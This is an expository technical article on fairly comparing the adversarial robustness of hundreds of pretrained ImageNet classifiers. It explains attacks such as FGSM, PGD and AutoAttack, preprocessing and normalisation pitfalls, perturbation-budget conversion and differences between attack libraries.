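# Comparing the adversarial robustness of many pretrained image classifiers under one attack

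## What is compared when many classifiers face the same attack

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks one label for it from a fixed list. Most research on these classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, usually with 1,000 classes, and tests them on its validation set of 50,000 images. The classifier is a neural network that computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and large models have several hundred million of them. A pretrained classifier is one whose developers have published the trained weights, so that anyone can download and use it without training it.

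A model zoo is a collection of pretrained models, usually by many authors, offered for download. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) took 265 networks from a general zoo called timm, short for PyTorch Image Models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides a public leaderboard and a narrower zoo of more than 80 models that resist attack. To be included, a network must have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while it classifies. A general zoo has no such conditions, and most of its models come from people who were trying to improve accuracy and did not consider attacks.

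Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can turn a network's correct prediction into a wrong one. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds it is called an attack. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier stays correct under attack. Most pretrained models are standard-trained, meaning they were trained on ordinary images. A minority are adversarially trained, meaning their developers attacked the training images during training so that the network would learn to classify the altered images correctly too.

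### From image file to network input

A network does not work on the image file. Between the two lies the input pipeline, which usually runs as follows.

1. Decoding turns the compressed file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255.
2. Resizing shrinks or enlarges the grid, often so that the shorter side has a set length.
3. Cropping cuts a square out of the middle. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.
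4. Scaling divides every value by 255, so that all of them lie between 0 and 1.
5. Normalisation subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another.

The lengths, sizes and constants vary from model to model, and some pipelines skip or merge a step. A model's native preprocessing is the version its authors specify for evaluation. The attack usually changes the 150,528 values after the crop, not the image file.

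### What the attacker may do

A threat model states what the attacker knows and which changes to the image count as legal. For the second half Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition. Let x be the original image, as a list of n values between 0 and 1. The attacker may submit any image z from the set

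S = { z : every value of z lies in [0, 1], and ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε }.

The number ε is the budget, the largest perturbation that the threat model permits. It means nothing until one has also fixed the pixel scale and the norm ‖·‖, which is the rule for measuring the size of a perturbation δ = z − x. Two norms cover most of the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. If an attacker shifts all 150,528 values by 4/255, which is four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, the ℓ∞ size is about 0.016 and the ℓ2 size is about 6.1. If the attacker instead changes only one value, from 0 to 1, both sizes are 1. An ℓ∞ budget therefore permits a faint change everywhere, while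 an ℓ2 budget also permits a strong change in a few places.

Researchers keep ε small enough that the image's true label should stay the same; for ImageNet, Croce and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Strictly, an image should count as safe only if no image in S fools the model, but nobody can check all of S for a large network. An attack searches S for an adversarial example and may miss one that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and how tight the bound is depends on the attack.

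### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The simplest attack in wide use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015. It relies on the loss L, a number that measures how badly the network's output f(x) fits the correct label y. During training one adjusts the weights to make the loss small. FGSM holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

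x′ = clip( x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)) )

Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss changes as one value in the image increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the image, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget would raise it more. The clip then brings any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula with a minus sign and another class t in place of y. This is the targeted form, which tries to make the classifier predict t, while the untargeted form tries to cause any mistake.

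The loss is not a straight-line function, so one large step often lands in the wrong place. Projected gradient descent, PGD, which Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) )

Here η is the step size, and x₀ is either the original image or a random point in S. P is the projection: whenever a step has left S, it returns the nearest image inside. For the ℓ∞ norm this takes one line per value,

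P(z)ᵢ = min( max(zᵢ, xᵢ − ε, 0), xᵢ + ε, 1 ).

If a pixel value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 2, two upward steps bring it to 104. A third would bring it to 106, but the projection returns it to 104. If the gradient then changes sign, the value can come down again, which is impossible with a single FGSM step. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and if the total perturbation δ becomes longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to δ · ε/‖δ‖₂. Clipping to the pixel range afterwards keeps the perturbation within the budget, since it can only bring the image closer to the original.

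P keeps the total change to each pixel value within the budget ε. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) prints the PGD update without P and with ε as the step size. Read literally, its ten steps of 8/255 could change a value by 80/255, ten times the budget. The formula is presumably shorthand; the paper cites Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, for its settings. Su and colleagues keep their iterative FGSM within the budget differently, by taking T steps of size ε/T, so the total change cannot exceed ε.

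Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and differ in the loss they maximise. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 changes per image, guided by the network's outputs. The four run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break, and an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. The user sets no step size or other parameter, which is a large part of its appeal for testing hundreds of models.

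Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works instead of using a fixed budget. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises the sum of the squared ℓ2 distance from the original image and a term that stays positive until a wrong class scores highest. EAD, a related attack, adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes. PGD can also be used to find a smallest perturbation by running a binary search over the budget, as Linsley and colleagues did.

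### White-box and transfer attacks

FGSM and PGD need the gradient of the network under test, so the attacker must have its weights. This is the white-box setting. In a white-box comparison of 300 models, "the same attack" means the same procedure, which produces a different set of adversarial images for each model.

A transfer attack needs no access to the target. The attacker makes adversarial images on one model, the surrogate, and shows the same images to all the other models, the targets, hoping they make the same mistakes. Su and colleagues did this for all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 networks. Because the attacker has to guess what will fool the target, transfer results depend on the surrogate as well as the target, whereas white-box results concern the worst an informed attacker can do to a model within the budget.

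### What the comparisons are for

Researchers compare many models to rank them, test a design choice, or correlate robustness with another property. Not everything has to be equal in each case.

A ranking puts models in order, for instance for an engineer who has to choose one. Hesse and colleagues built a score for this, QUBA, which combines nine qualities of a classifier, including adversarial robustness. The models can differ in any way, since the engineer is choosing among them as they are, but they must all be tested on the same images and under the same threat model in the same units. The attack must also get about equally close to the worst case on every model, which is the hard condition to meet. If it works well on one network and poorly on another, the second rises in the ranking without being any more robust.

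Measuring the effect of a design choice, such as adversarial training, a larger training set, or a particular architecture, requires an equal test and models that match in everything except that choice. Downloaded models seldom match this closely. Hesse and colleagues therefore compare only networks that exist in both versions, with minor deviations where necessary. For adversarial training, they found 11 such pairs among 326 models.

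When a study looks for a correlation, it treats the model zoo as a sample. Linsley and colleagues, for example, compared each network's ImageNet accuracy with the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools it. The models need not be, and could not be, alike in every other respect, but their other differences must not correlate with the property under study. If the more accurate models also take larger images, and image size itself changes how easily an attack succeeds within the budget, then accuracy and robustness can correlate solely because of image size. A correlation also treats the models as independent observations, which is doubtful when twenty of them are different sizes of one architecture from one laboratory.

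The practice has grown quickly. The table lists four studies that compared ImageNet models. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is known as ARES-Bench.

| Year | Study | Models | Source of the models | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Su and colleagues | 18 | Published networks from seven architecture families | FGSM, iterative FGSM, C&W, EAD; transfer between all pairs |
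| 2023 | Liu and colleagues | 55 | Partly released models, partly trained by the study's authors | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack; five transfer attacks |
| 2023 | Linsley and colleagues | 283 | 265 from timm; 18 trained by the study's authors | ℓ2 PGD, 3 steps, with binary search |
| 2025 | Hesse and colleagues | 326 | Publicly available models, most of them unchanged, some fine-tuned by the study's authors | FGSM and PGD at 8/255, 10 steps |

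With 18 networks one can still read every model's documentation and look at every result, but with 326 one writes a loop that passes the same settings to each model. Identical settings do not make the tests identical, because the models define their inputs and outputs differently. A budget of 0.0157 (4/255) permits a change of four brightness steps if the network takes values from 0 to 1, but only two if it takes values from −1 to 1. Models also differ in image size. The three MobileNets that Su and colleagues tested take images of 128, 160 and 224 pixels a side, as their names indicate, so an attacker can change 49,152 values on the smallest and 150,528 on the largest. Croce and colleagues needed a separate provision in RobustBench for models of different resolution.

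Differences between the models' outputs can also skew the comparison, and they are harder to spot than differences in inputs. The C&W attack has a setting κ, the margin in logits by which the wrong class must lead before the attack counts as a success. Su and colleagues point out that the range of the logits varies between networks, so the same κ can be fairly easy to reach on one model and almost impossible on another, whatever their robustness.

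## Loading each model with the preprocessing it was built for

The weights file of a pretrained classifier usually doesn't include instructions for preprocessing images. These may be in a configuration entry, on a documentation page or in a library function. A researcher who preprocesses the images incorrectly still gets 1,000 scores for each one, usually with no error message.

torchvision, the image library that accompanies the neural network framework PyTorch, has no standard way to prepare images for its pretrained models. The right preprocessing depends on how a model was trained, and it can differ between model families, between variants within a family, and even between two versions of the weights for one architecture. PyTorch's current page, *Models and pre-trained weights*, explains this, but older documentation told users that all pretrained models took images "normalized in the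 same way".

ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network and the usual reference model, is an example of the last case. torchvision offers two sets of weights for it, with accuracies of 76.13% and 80.858%. The older loading command, `pretrained=True`, loads the first set. The option `DEFAULT` currently loads the second, but PyTorch warns that the default may change. So two laboratories can both report results for "torchvision's ResNet-50" after attacking different networks. ViT-B/16, a transformer that splits the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, has three sets of weights, with accuracies from 81.072% to 85.304%. A comparison should report the exact name of the weights as well as the architecture.

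### What varies along the pipeline

ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files, and two decoders can turn the same file into pixel grids that differ by one brightness level in a few places, which is probably the least harmful difference in the pipeline. Hugging Face hosts timm, and the sample code in its *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* opens the file with the Python library Pillow. PyTorch's current example uses torchvision's own decoder.

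Resizing and cropping differ more. According to PyTorch's *resnet50*, both ResNet-50s take a central crop of 224 pixels, but the user first resizes the image to 256 pixels for the older weights and to 232 for the newer ones. Hugging Face's *Data*, the reference page for timm's image loading, defines the crop ratio as the output size divided by the resize size, which gives 0.875 for the older weights and 0.966 for the newer ones. On a square photograph, the older model receives 77% of the area and the newer one 93%, so an object near the edge can be in one input and missing from the other.

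Interpolation, the rule for computing new pixels from old ones, varies too. Both ResNet-50s use bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, while some other models use bicubic interpolation, which uses sixteen. Some libraries also smooth the image before shrinking it, which affects fine texture.

timm has three ways of making a photograph square. "Center", the default, keeps the proportions and cuts off what sticks out, "squash" distorts the picture to fit, and "border" pads it. A question on PyTorch's forum, *Timm models default_cfg*, illustrates how easily one gets this wrong. The user had found the settings for BEiT, a vision transformer: 224 pixels, bicubic, mean and standard deviation 0.5. The user's draft code resized every photograph straight to 224 by 224, which squashes it, although timm crops by default. The user also asked whether the loaded model would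 apply the settings itself. In timm it does not; one has to fetch the settings and build the pipeline from them, as the sample code on the ResNet-50 model card does.

That model card also gives two image sizes, 224 pixels for training and 288 for testing. At 288 pixels, the input has 248,832 values instead of 150,528. How the extra values affect robustness is a separate question.

Scaling and normalisation vary the most across libraries. Keras, a framework closely tied to Google's TensorFlow, provides one function with three modes, which TensorFlow's *preprocess input* lists as "caffe", "tf" and "torch". The "tf" mode scales pixels to between −1 and 1. The "torch" mode scales them to between 0 and 1, then normalises each channel with ImageNet's statistics. The "caffe" mode, named after an early framework, reverses the channels from red-green-blue (RGB) to blue-green-red (BGR) and subtracts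 ImageNet's average colour, without scaling the values. In TensorFlow's *imagenet utils*, an older version of the source code, the averages are 103.939, 116.779 and 123.68, and "caffe" is the default for ResNet-50.

The table follows a white pixel, 255 in every channel, through five pipelines.

| Model | Resizing and cropping | Treatment of the values | White pixel at the network's input |
|---|---|---|---|
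| ResNet-50, torchvision, older weights | 256, then central 224, bilinear | RGB; 0 to 1; means 0.485, 0.456, 0.406; deviations 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 |
| ResNet-50, torchvision, newer weights | 232, then central 224, bilinear | As above | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 |
| BEiT, timm | 224, bicubic | RGB; 0 to 1; mean and deviation 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| ResNet-50, Keras | Left to the user | BGR; 0 to 255; minus the average colour | 151.1, 138.2, 131.3 |
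| EfficientNet, Keras | Left to the user | RGB; 0 to 255; no change | 255, 255, 255 |

Some of these preprocessing schemes differ only in name. A mean and standard deviation of 0.5 turn x into (x − 0.5)/0.5 = 2x − 1, which is the same as the "tf" mode. The last row is different because, according to Keras' *EfficientNet models*, the rescaling layer is inside the network and the preprocessing function for this family returns the image unchanged. Dividing by 255 first would therefore give the network an almost black image.

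Other models do part of the work inside and part outside. In *Correct pre-processing for pretrained GoogLeNet*, another question on PyTorch's forum, a user noticed that torchvision's GoogLeNet transforms its input internally, although the instructions also call for the usual normalisation beforehand. The user suspected a double normalisation and wondered about several factors of 0.5 in the code. These factors point to a conversion. If u = (x − μ)/σ is the normalised value, then

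u · σ/0.5 + (μ − 0.5)/0.5 = (x − 0.5)/0.5.

The internal step therefore undoes the usual normalisation and puts the values on a scale from −1 to 1. A user who left out the outer step, thinking it was a mistake, would give the model wrongly scaled inputs.

The other conventions concern the network's output and its mode of operation. Each of the 1,000 scores is matched to a class only by its position. torchvision's class list comes with the weights and begins with tench, goldfish and great white shark. timm accepts a file that maps classes to positions. Some older TensorFlow models have 1,001 outputs, the first for "background", which shifts every other label by one.

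Many networks also contain layers that work differently during training. Dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. In PyTorch, `model.eval()` puts both into their fixed form. The tutorial *Pretrained Models* notes that this call does not turn off gradient tracking, and for ordinary classification it recommends a separate inference mode that does. A white-box attack needs evaluation mode but can't run in inference mode, because it uses the gradient.

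Torchvision's classifiers return logits, while Keras' EfficientNets return probabilities unless the user sets `classifier_activation=None`. The softmax function produces these probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. An attack library that expects logits will apply softmax a second time. With 1,000 classes, the cross-entropy loss then stays between about 5.9 and 6.9 whatever the network predicts, and its gradient almost vanishes on images that the network classifies confidently.

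### Putting the conventions inside the model

The usual remedy is to write a small wrapper for each network, so that every wrapped model g takes an RGB image x with values from 0 to 1 and returns 1,000 logits in one agreed order. If f is the network as downloaded, the wrappers for the models in the table are:

- torchvision's ResNet-50s: g(x) = f((x − μ)/σ)
- BEiT: g(x) = f(2x − 1)
- Keras' ResNet-50: g(x) = f(255 · r(x) − m), where r reverses the channel order and m is the average colour
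- Keras' EfficientNet: g(x) = f(255 · x)

Croce and colleagues recommend the same arrangement to people who add models to RobustBench. Their example is a network class that first subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The attack then runs on the scale from 0 to 1 for every model, so nobody has to convert the budget into normalised units. Decoding, resizing and cropping stay outside the wrapper because the attack changes pixel values after the crop. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues require submitters to specify these steps by choosing a ready-made pipeline or providing code.

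### Reproducing the published accuracy

Before the first attack, each wrapped model should classify the unattacked validation images, and its accuracy should match the figure its developers published. PyTorch lists an accuracy for every classifier in torchvision, measured on one crop per image. Some papers average predictions over several crops, so their figures will not match a single-crop result. The check has to use the same loader and wrapper as the attack, because a good result from the library's ready-made pipeline does not show that the researcher's own code preprocesses the images correctly.

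Scaling mistakes are the easiest to find. A network built for values up to 2.64 that receives values up to 255, or the reverse, will probably score near chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes. With a label list that is off by one, accuracy is only slightly higher. Leaving the model in training mode can lower accuracy nearly as much if the batches are small or the images are sorted by class, but lowers it less if the batches are large and well mixed.

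Wrong normalisation constants are harder to spot. Suppose a researcher applies BEiT's rule, 2x − 1, to torchvision's ResNet-50. For the red channel, this gives the network the same input as the correct rule would give for the value

x′ = 0.458x + 0.256.

Black becomes 0.256 and full red 0.714. The photograph looks faded but its shapes are intact, and the network may well classify most such images correctly. The attacker's change shrinks by the same factor as the contrast, so 4/255 reaches the network as 1.8/255. Because both shrink, it is hard to predict whether the model will look more or less robust, but the test is no longer the one the researcher describes.

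The reverse mistake, using ImageNet's constants on BEiT, gives x′ = 2.18x − 0.56 in the red channel. This more than doubles the contrast and maps black to −0.56 and white to 1.62, both outside the range of ordinary images. Swapping colour channels belongs in the same group because the objects keep their shapes and only the balance of red and blue changes.

Few studies measure how much accuracy a model loses under the wrong preprocessing. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared 13 convolutional networks (CNNs) and transformers from timm, using one pipeline for all of them: resize to 256, crop to 224, and normalise with the mean and standard deviation of the training set. An appendix repeats the tests with the pipeline that timm specifies for each model. The accuracy of BiT-R152x4, a very wide CNN, rose from 78.16% to 84.49%.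 The 6.33-point difference cannot be attributed to normalisation alone, since a model-specific pipeline can also change the image size, crop and interpolation. But 78.16% is a plausible accuracy for an ImageNet classifier, so only a comparison with the published figure would reveal the problem.

Croce and colleagues include two kinds of accuracy check in RobustBench's automatic tests. The quick check tests whether a model's accuracy on 200 images exceeds a threshold, such as 70%. The slower check compares its accuracy on 10,000 images with a stored value. BiT-R152x4 with the wrong preprocessing would most likely pass the quick check and fail the slower one.

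Testing on more images makes it possible to detect smaller errors. Attacks take a lot of compute, so Croce and colleagues use a fixed random sample of 5,000 ImageNet validation images. For a model with 76% accuracy, the standard error on such a sample is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 5,000), or about 0.6 points, so sampling alone could explain a one-point gap from the published figure. A clean run takes far less compute than an attack and can cover all 50,000 validation images. The developers usually used the same images, in which case sampling can't explain a gap.

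Even then the match will not be perfect. When Croce and colleagues extended RobustBench to ImageNet, they found that using different versions of PyTorch and torchvision changed the same model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight of the 5,000 images. They suspect small changes in how the libraries implement steps such as resizing. This is consistent with their noticing nothing similar on their other datasets, whose images are small and need no resizing. They fixed the versions at PyTorch 1.7.1 and torchvision 0.8.2, and they don't expect the variation to affect the ranking.

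Their tables contain another gap of this size. The standard-trained ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52% in the ImageNet attack table and 76.72% in the corruption table, although both use the same 5,000 images. They do not explain the difference. On the full validation set, a gap therefore needs an explanation only if it exceeds about 0.2 points.

This tolerance lets some mistakes through. A slightly wrong resize size or interpolation rule may lower accuracy by only a few tenths of a point, which is too little to distinguish from noise on a sample of 5,000 images. Using probabilities in place of logits does not change the accuracy, because softmax keeps the order of the scores. The 8-bit networks in torchvision can also pass. They store numbers as integers to save memory, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they are useless as targets for FGSM or PGD. The 8-bit ResNet-50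 still scores 75.92%, only 0.21 points below the original, because accuracy on clean images does not depend on the gradients these attacks need.

### A needless resize and a changed ranking

A pipeline can also pass the clean check but be wrong for the images used in the experiment. Besides its attack leaderboards, RobustBench has leaderboards for common corruptions, which average a model's accuracy over different types and strengths of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog. For ImageNet, these leaderboards use the ImageNet-C dataset, whose images are already cropped to 224 by 224 pixels.

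Until May 2022, Croce and colleagues nevertheless enlarged these images to 256 pixels and cropped them back to 224, as is usual for raw photographs. This cut off about 23% of each image and interpolated the rest. When they removed the step, the first and second entries swapped places.

The correction applied only to the corruption leaderboard, and no similar correction is on record for the attack leaderboard. A needless resize may distort corruption scores in particular, because interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens the noise being tested, and some models can benefit from this more than others. The same mistake can also happen in transfer experiments, when someone saves adversarial images after the crop and later loads them through the full pipeline.

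### Native or uniform preprocessing

Once every model reproduces its published accuracy, the researcher still has to choose between each model's native preprocessing and one pipeline for all. That choice is open only for image size, crop ratio and interpolation. Pixel range, channel order, mean and standard deviation are part of the network, and changing them from their training values gives it incorrect input. The uniform pipeline of Pinto and colleagues also fixed the mean and standard deviation, which is hard to defend for any model trained with different constants.

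If each photograph is cropped and resized the same way for all models, every model classifies the same 150,528 values, and the attacker chooses from the same set of permitted images. With native preprocessing, the models still start from the same photograph, but each gets the crop and resolution its developers intended. Croce and colleagues chose native preprocessing for RobustBench. They treat preprocessing and resolution as design choices, like the architecture, and concede that the attacker's search space is then "not fully comparable" between models.

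Overfitting to the test images can hardly explain the more than six points of accuracy that BiT-R152x4 lost under the uniform pipeline. Pinto and colleagues defend that pipeline because choosing model-specific settings by their accuracy on the test images inflates that accuracy, and they would want a separate set of images for the choice. The worry is legitimate, since developers usually report accuracy on the same 50,000 images on which they may have tuned the crop. But the standard error on 50,000 images is only about 0.2 points, so picking the best of a handful of crop settings can hardly gain more than a few tenths of a point by luck.

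The damage was also uneven. With timm's pipelines, only the BiT results changed dramatically, and the conclusions about the study's other three families, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, did not change. For most BiT networks, calibration error on ordinary images (the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy) roughly halved.

On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that its creators selected because ResNets misclassify them, the smallest BiT had scored 10.97%. Pinto and colleagues give its new score as 38.98% in the text, but their table lists that number under a different dataset and 26.89% under ImageNet-A. Either figure puts it ahead of ViT-B/16, which had been ahead and scores 23.31% with its own pipeline. None of these tests involved an attack, but the choice of pipeline was enough to reverse the order of two models in a comparison of robustness to unusual images. Using one pipeline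 for every model favours those whose developers used something similar.

Native preprocessing also puts some models at a disadvantage. A model that takes small images or cuts off a wide margin gets less information from the photograph than its competitors, so a higher score may reflect a better crop rather than a better network. This hardly matters for a ranking used to choose a model, since the chosen model will run with its native pipeline anyway. In a study of architecture or training, however, the crop is one more difference between the models. Such a study can include only models with the same native input size and crop, or run the comparison with both native and shared preprocessing, as Pinto and colleagues did. Attacking 300 models twice takes a lot of compute, but a second round on a few models from each family, preferably those with the most unusual pipelines, would show whether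 the ranking depends on the preprocessing.

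## Giving every model the same perturbation budget

If normalisation happens in the data loader instead of the wrapper, the loader shifts and rescales the pixel values before the attack runs, so the budget ε applies to the rescaled values. The same ε then allows a different amount of change to the photograph for each model.

### Converting a budget between scales

Let x be a pixel value between 0 and 1 in colour channel c, with mean μ and standard deviation σ for that channel. The normalised value is u = (x − μ)/σ. If the attacker changes x by δ, the normalised value changes by

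(x + δ − μ)/σ − (x − μ)/σ = δ/σ.

The mean cancels out. A limit of ε on the normalised change, |δ/σ| ≤ ε, is therefore the same as |δ| ≤ σ · ε, which gives the conversion

pixel budget = σ × normalised budget.

The rule also holds for an ℓ2 budget if all three channels have the same deviation. The table shows the rule applied to ε = 0.03, a value common in example code, and to the reverse problem of finding the ε that permits a change of four brightness steps.

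| Values that the attack changes | Brightness steps permitted by ε = 0.03 | ε needed for four brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1 | 7.65 | 0.0157 |
| Pixels from −1 to 1 (mean and deviation 0.5) | 3.83 | 0.0314 |
| Pixels normalised with ImageNet's constants | 1.75 red, 1.71 green, 1.72 blue | 0.0685 red, 0.0700 green, 0.0697 blue |
| Pixels from 0 to 255 | 0.03 | 4 |

Unequal perturbation budgets can decide a ranking. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD on the 50,000 validation images. The least robust model at 2/255, a small transformer called ViT-Tiny/32, kept an accuracy of 20.17%, which is higher than the 19.00% kept by the most robust model at 4/255, ResNetRS152.

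Suppose someone attacks all 36 models with ε = 4/255 (0.0157), but the loader has already scaled ViT-Tiny/32's images to between −1 and 1. That model's real budget is then 2/255, and it comes first with 20.17%. With the correct budget, it scores 5.54% and comes last.

Awad and colleagues ran into this problem with TensorFlow's models. MobileNet's preprocessing function scales pixels to between −1 and 1 outside the network, so an ε of 1 applied after this step equals 127.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. They added a preprocessing layer to every model that lacked one.

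### Clipping, step sizes and unequal channels

If an attack receives normalised images but clips them to between 0 and 1 after enforcing the budget, it damages them and makes the model look much less robust than it is. With ImageNet's constants, the normalised red channel runs from −2.12 for black to 2.25 for full red. Normalised values of 0 and 1 correspond to pixel values of 0.485 and 0.714, so clipping raises every darker value to 0.485 and lowers every brighter one to 0.714. A black pixel's red value changes by 124 brightness steps, whatever the budget.

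In *set_normalization_used*, Torchattacks user talrub (2024) asked why the library undoes normalisation before an attack, since their network was trained on normalised images. A contributor answered that the algorithm works on values from 0 to 1. The user objected that MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, already has values in that range, but this is true only before normalisation. With MNIST's usual constants, a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, black becomes −0.42 and white becomes 2.8. Clipping at 0 and 1 would therefore turn white strokes into a grey of about 0.44 on the original scale.

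A wider clipping range only partly solves this, because each channel has its own limits. alpaca raised the problem for CleverHans, another attack library, in *cleverhans clip min clip max when they vary by channels*. The reply described a workaround that some people use, a single range wide enough for all channels. For ImageNet's constants, this range runs from −2.12 to 2.64. The upper limit is white in the blue channel, but in the red channel it corresponds to a pixel value of 1.09, which no image file can contain. The attacker can then brighten pixels already at full brightness by as much as the budget allows.

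Step sizes can also end up in the wrong units. Torchattacks takes PGD's budget and step size as separate absolute numbers, by default 8/255 and 2/255, with ten steps. If a researcher attacking normalised inputs converts the budget by dividing 8/255 by 0.225 but forgets to convert the step size, each step moves a pixel by only 0.45 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. Ten steps then move it by at most 4.5 levels, little more than half of the permitted 8. A random starting point brings some pixels closer to the limit, but in random directions. On a network that takes values from 0 to 255, ten steps of 2/255 add up to less than a tenth of one level, so the attack has almost no effect and the model looks robust.

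The opposite error, a step size too large for the budget, can occur when someone tries several budgets in turn. If the budget drops to 1/255 and the step size stays at 2/255, every step moves a pixel from one limit to the other, and PGD can no longer try values in between. Defining the step size as a fraction of the budget is safer. The default step size in Torchattacks is a quarter of the default budget, and Awad and colleagues describe ε/T, the budget divided by the number of steps, as the general choice. A paper should report the step size either way, because the Torchattacks reference lists 2/255 as PGD's default but its usage example sets 1/255.

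Unequal standard deviations are a smaller problem. If a single normalised budget covers all three of ImageNet's channels, the red channel can change by about 2% more than the green. This difference hardly matters next to a factor of two or four, but it can matter for a model with very different constants. It disappears when normalisation is part of the model.

### Rounding to 8 bits

Attacks compute fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores each value as an 8-bit whole number. Saving an adversarial image therefore rounds its values, and the rounded image may no longer fool the model.

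Rounding usually does little damage to ℓ∞ attacks when the budget is a whole number of brightness steps. With a budget of 4, FGSM changes nearly every value by exactly 4, so 100 becomes 104 or 96 and needs no rounding. PGD with a random start produces fractions, but rounding cannot take them outside the budget, because if the original value is a whole number and the altered one is within 4 of it, the nearest whole number is too. Rounding can exceed a fractional budget. With ε = 0.03 on pixels from 0 to 1, the attack can change a value by 7.65 steps, which the file will store as a change of 8.

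ℓ2 attacks lose more, because they can spread a small total over many pixels. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over 150,528 values, each one changes by 0.5/√150,528 = 0.0013, or a third of a brightness step. Rounding then restores the original image exactly. Real ℓ2 perturbations are uneven, so part of them survives, but every change below half a step disappears.

Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation are vulnerable for a second reason. They aim for a point just past the boundary between two classes, and a slight rounding error can push the image back across it. The C&W attack in Torchattacks uses κ = 0 by default, so it doesn't enforce a safety margin.

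Saving an adversarial image can also change its pixel values. Some conversion routines truncate instead of rounding, so 103.9999, a floating-point version of 104, becomes 103. JPEG compression discards fine detail and can change a pixel by several steps in either direction, so adversarial images should be saved in a lossless format such as PNG or as an array of floating-point numbers. If the pipeline resizes images in floating point, the originals also contain fractional values, which should be rounded before the attack.

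Whether to score the rounded or the unrounded images depends on the threat model. The set S of permitted images includes images with fractional pixel values, but an attacker who has to submit a file cannot use them. Either version can be used for a comparison as long as the same version is used for every model.

### How attack libraries handle bounds and normalisation

Four widely used libraries differ in what the user must specify. Foolbox requires the pixel limits to wrap a model and optionally accepts a mean and standard deviation. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox makes the limits optional too. Torchattacks fixes the range at 0 to 1, and Croce and Hein's instructions for the AutoAttack code specify the same range. Those instructions remain in the change history of *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version by Liu, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025).

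| Library | Pixel range | Normalisation | Scale of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | Required argument `bounds` | Optional argument `preprocessing` | That of the bounds |
| Torchattacks | Always 0 to 1 | A layer in the model, or `set_normalization_used` | 0 to 1 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Optional argument `clip_values`; none by default | Optional argument `preprocessing`; by default subtracts 0 and divides by 1 | That of the images the user passes |
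| AutoAttack | Always 0 to 1 | No argument; the user's own function has to include it | 0 to 1 |

The flexible libraries make mistakes easier in a loop over many models. An old example in Foolbox's *Python toolbox to create adversarial examples that fool neural networks* sets up Keras' ResNet-50 with bounds of 0 and 255. This is correct for that network, but Foolbox's own examples give torchvision's models bounds of 0 and 1. A loop that passes 4/255 to both kinds would permit a change of four brightness steps on the torchvision models but only 0.016 of a step on the Keras model. Foolbox's current version includes `transform_bounds`, which changes a model's scale and adjusts the preprocessing to match, so the loop can first put every model on a scale of 0 to 1.

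By default, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox accepts normalised images without a warning. It also sets no clipping limits, so an altered pixel can fall outside the valid range from black to white. The library accepts a separate limit for every input value, which would solve the problem that alpaca raised, but one pair of limits is enough if normalisation happens inside the model. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet*, a tutorial for a fifth library, does this and enforces limits of 0 and 1 before the image is normalised.

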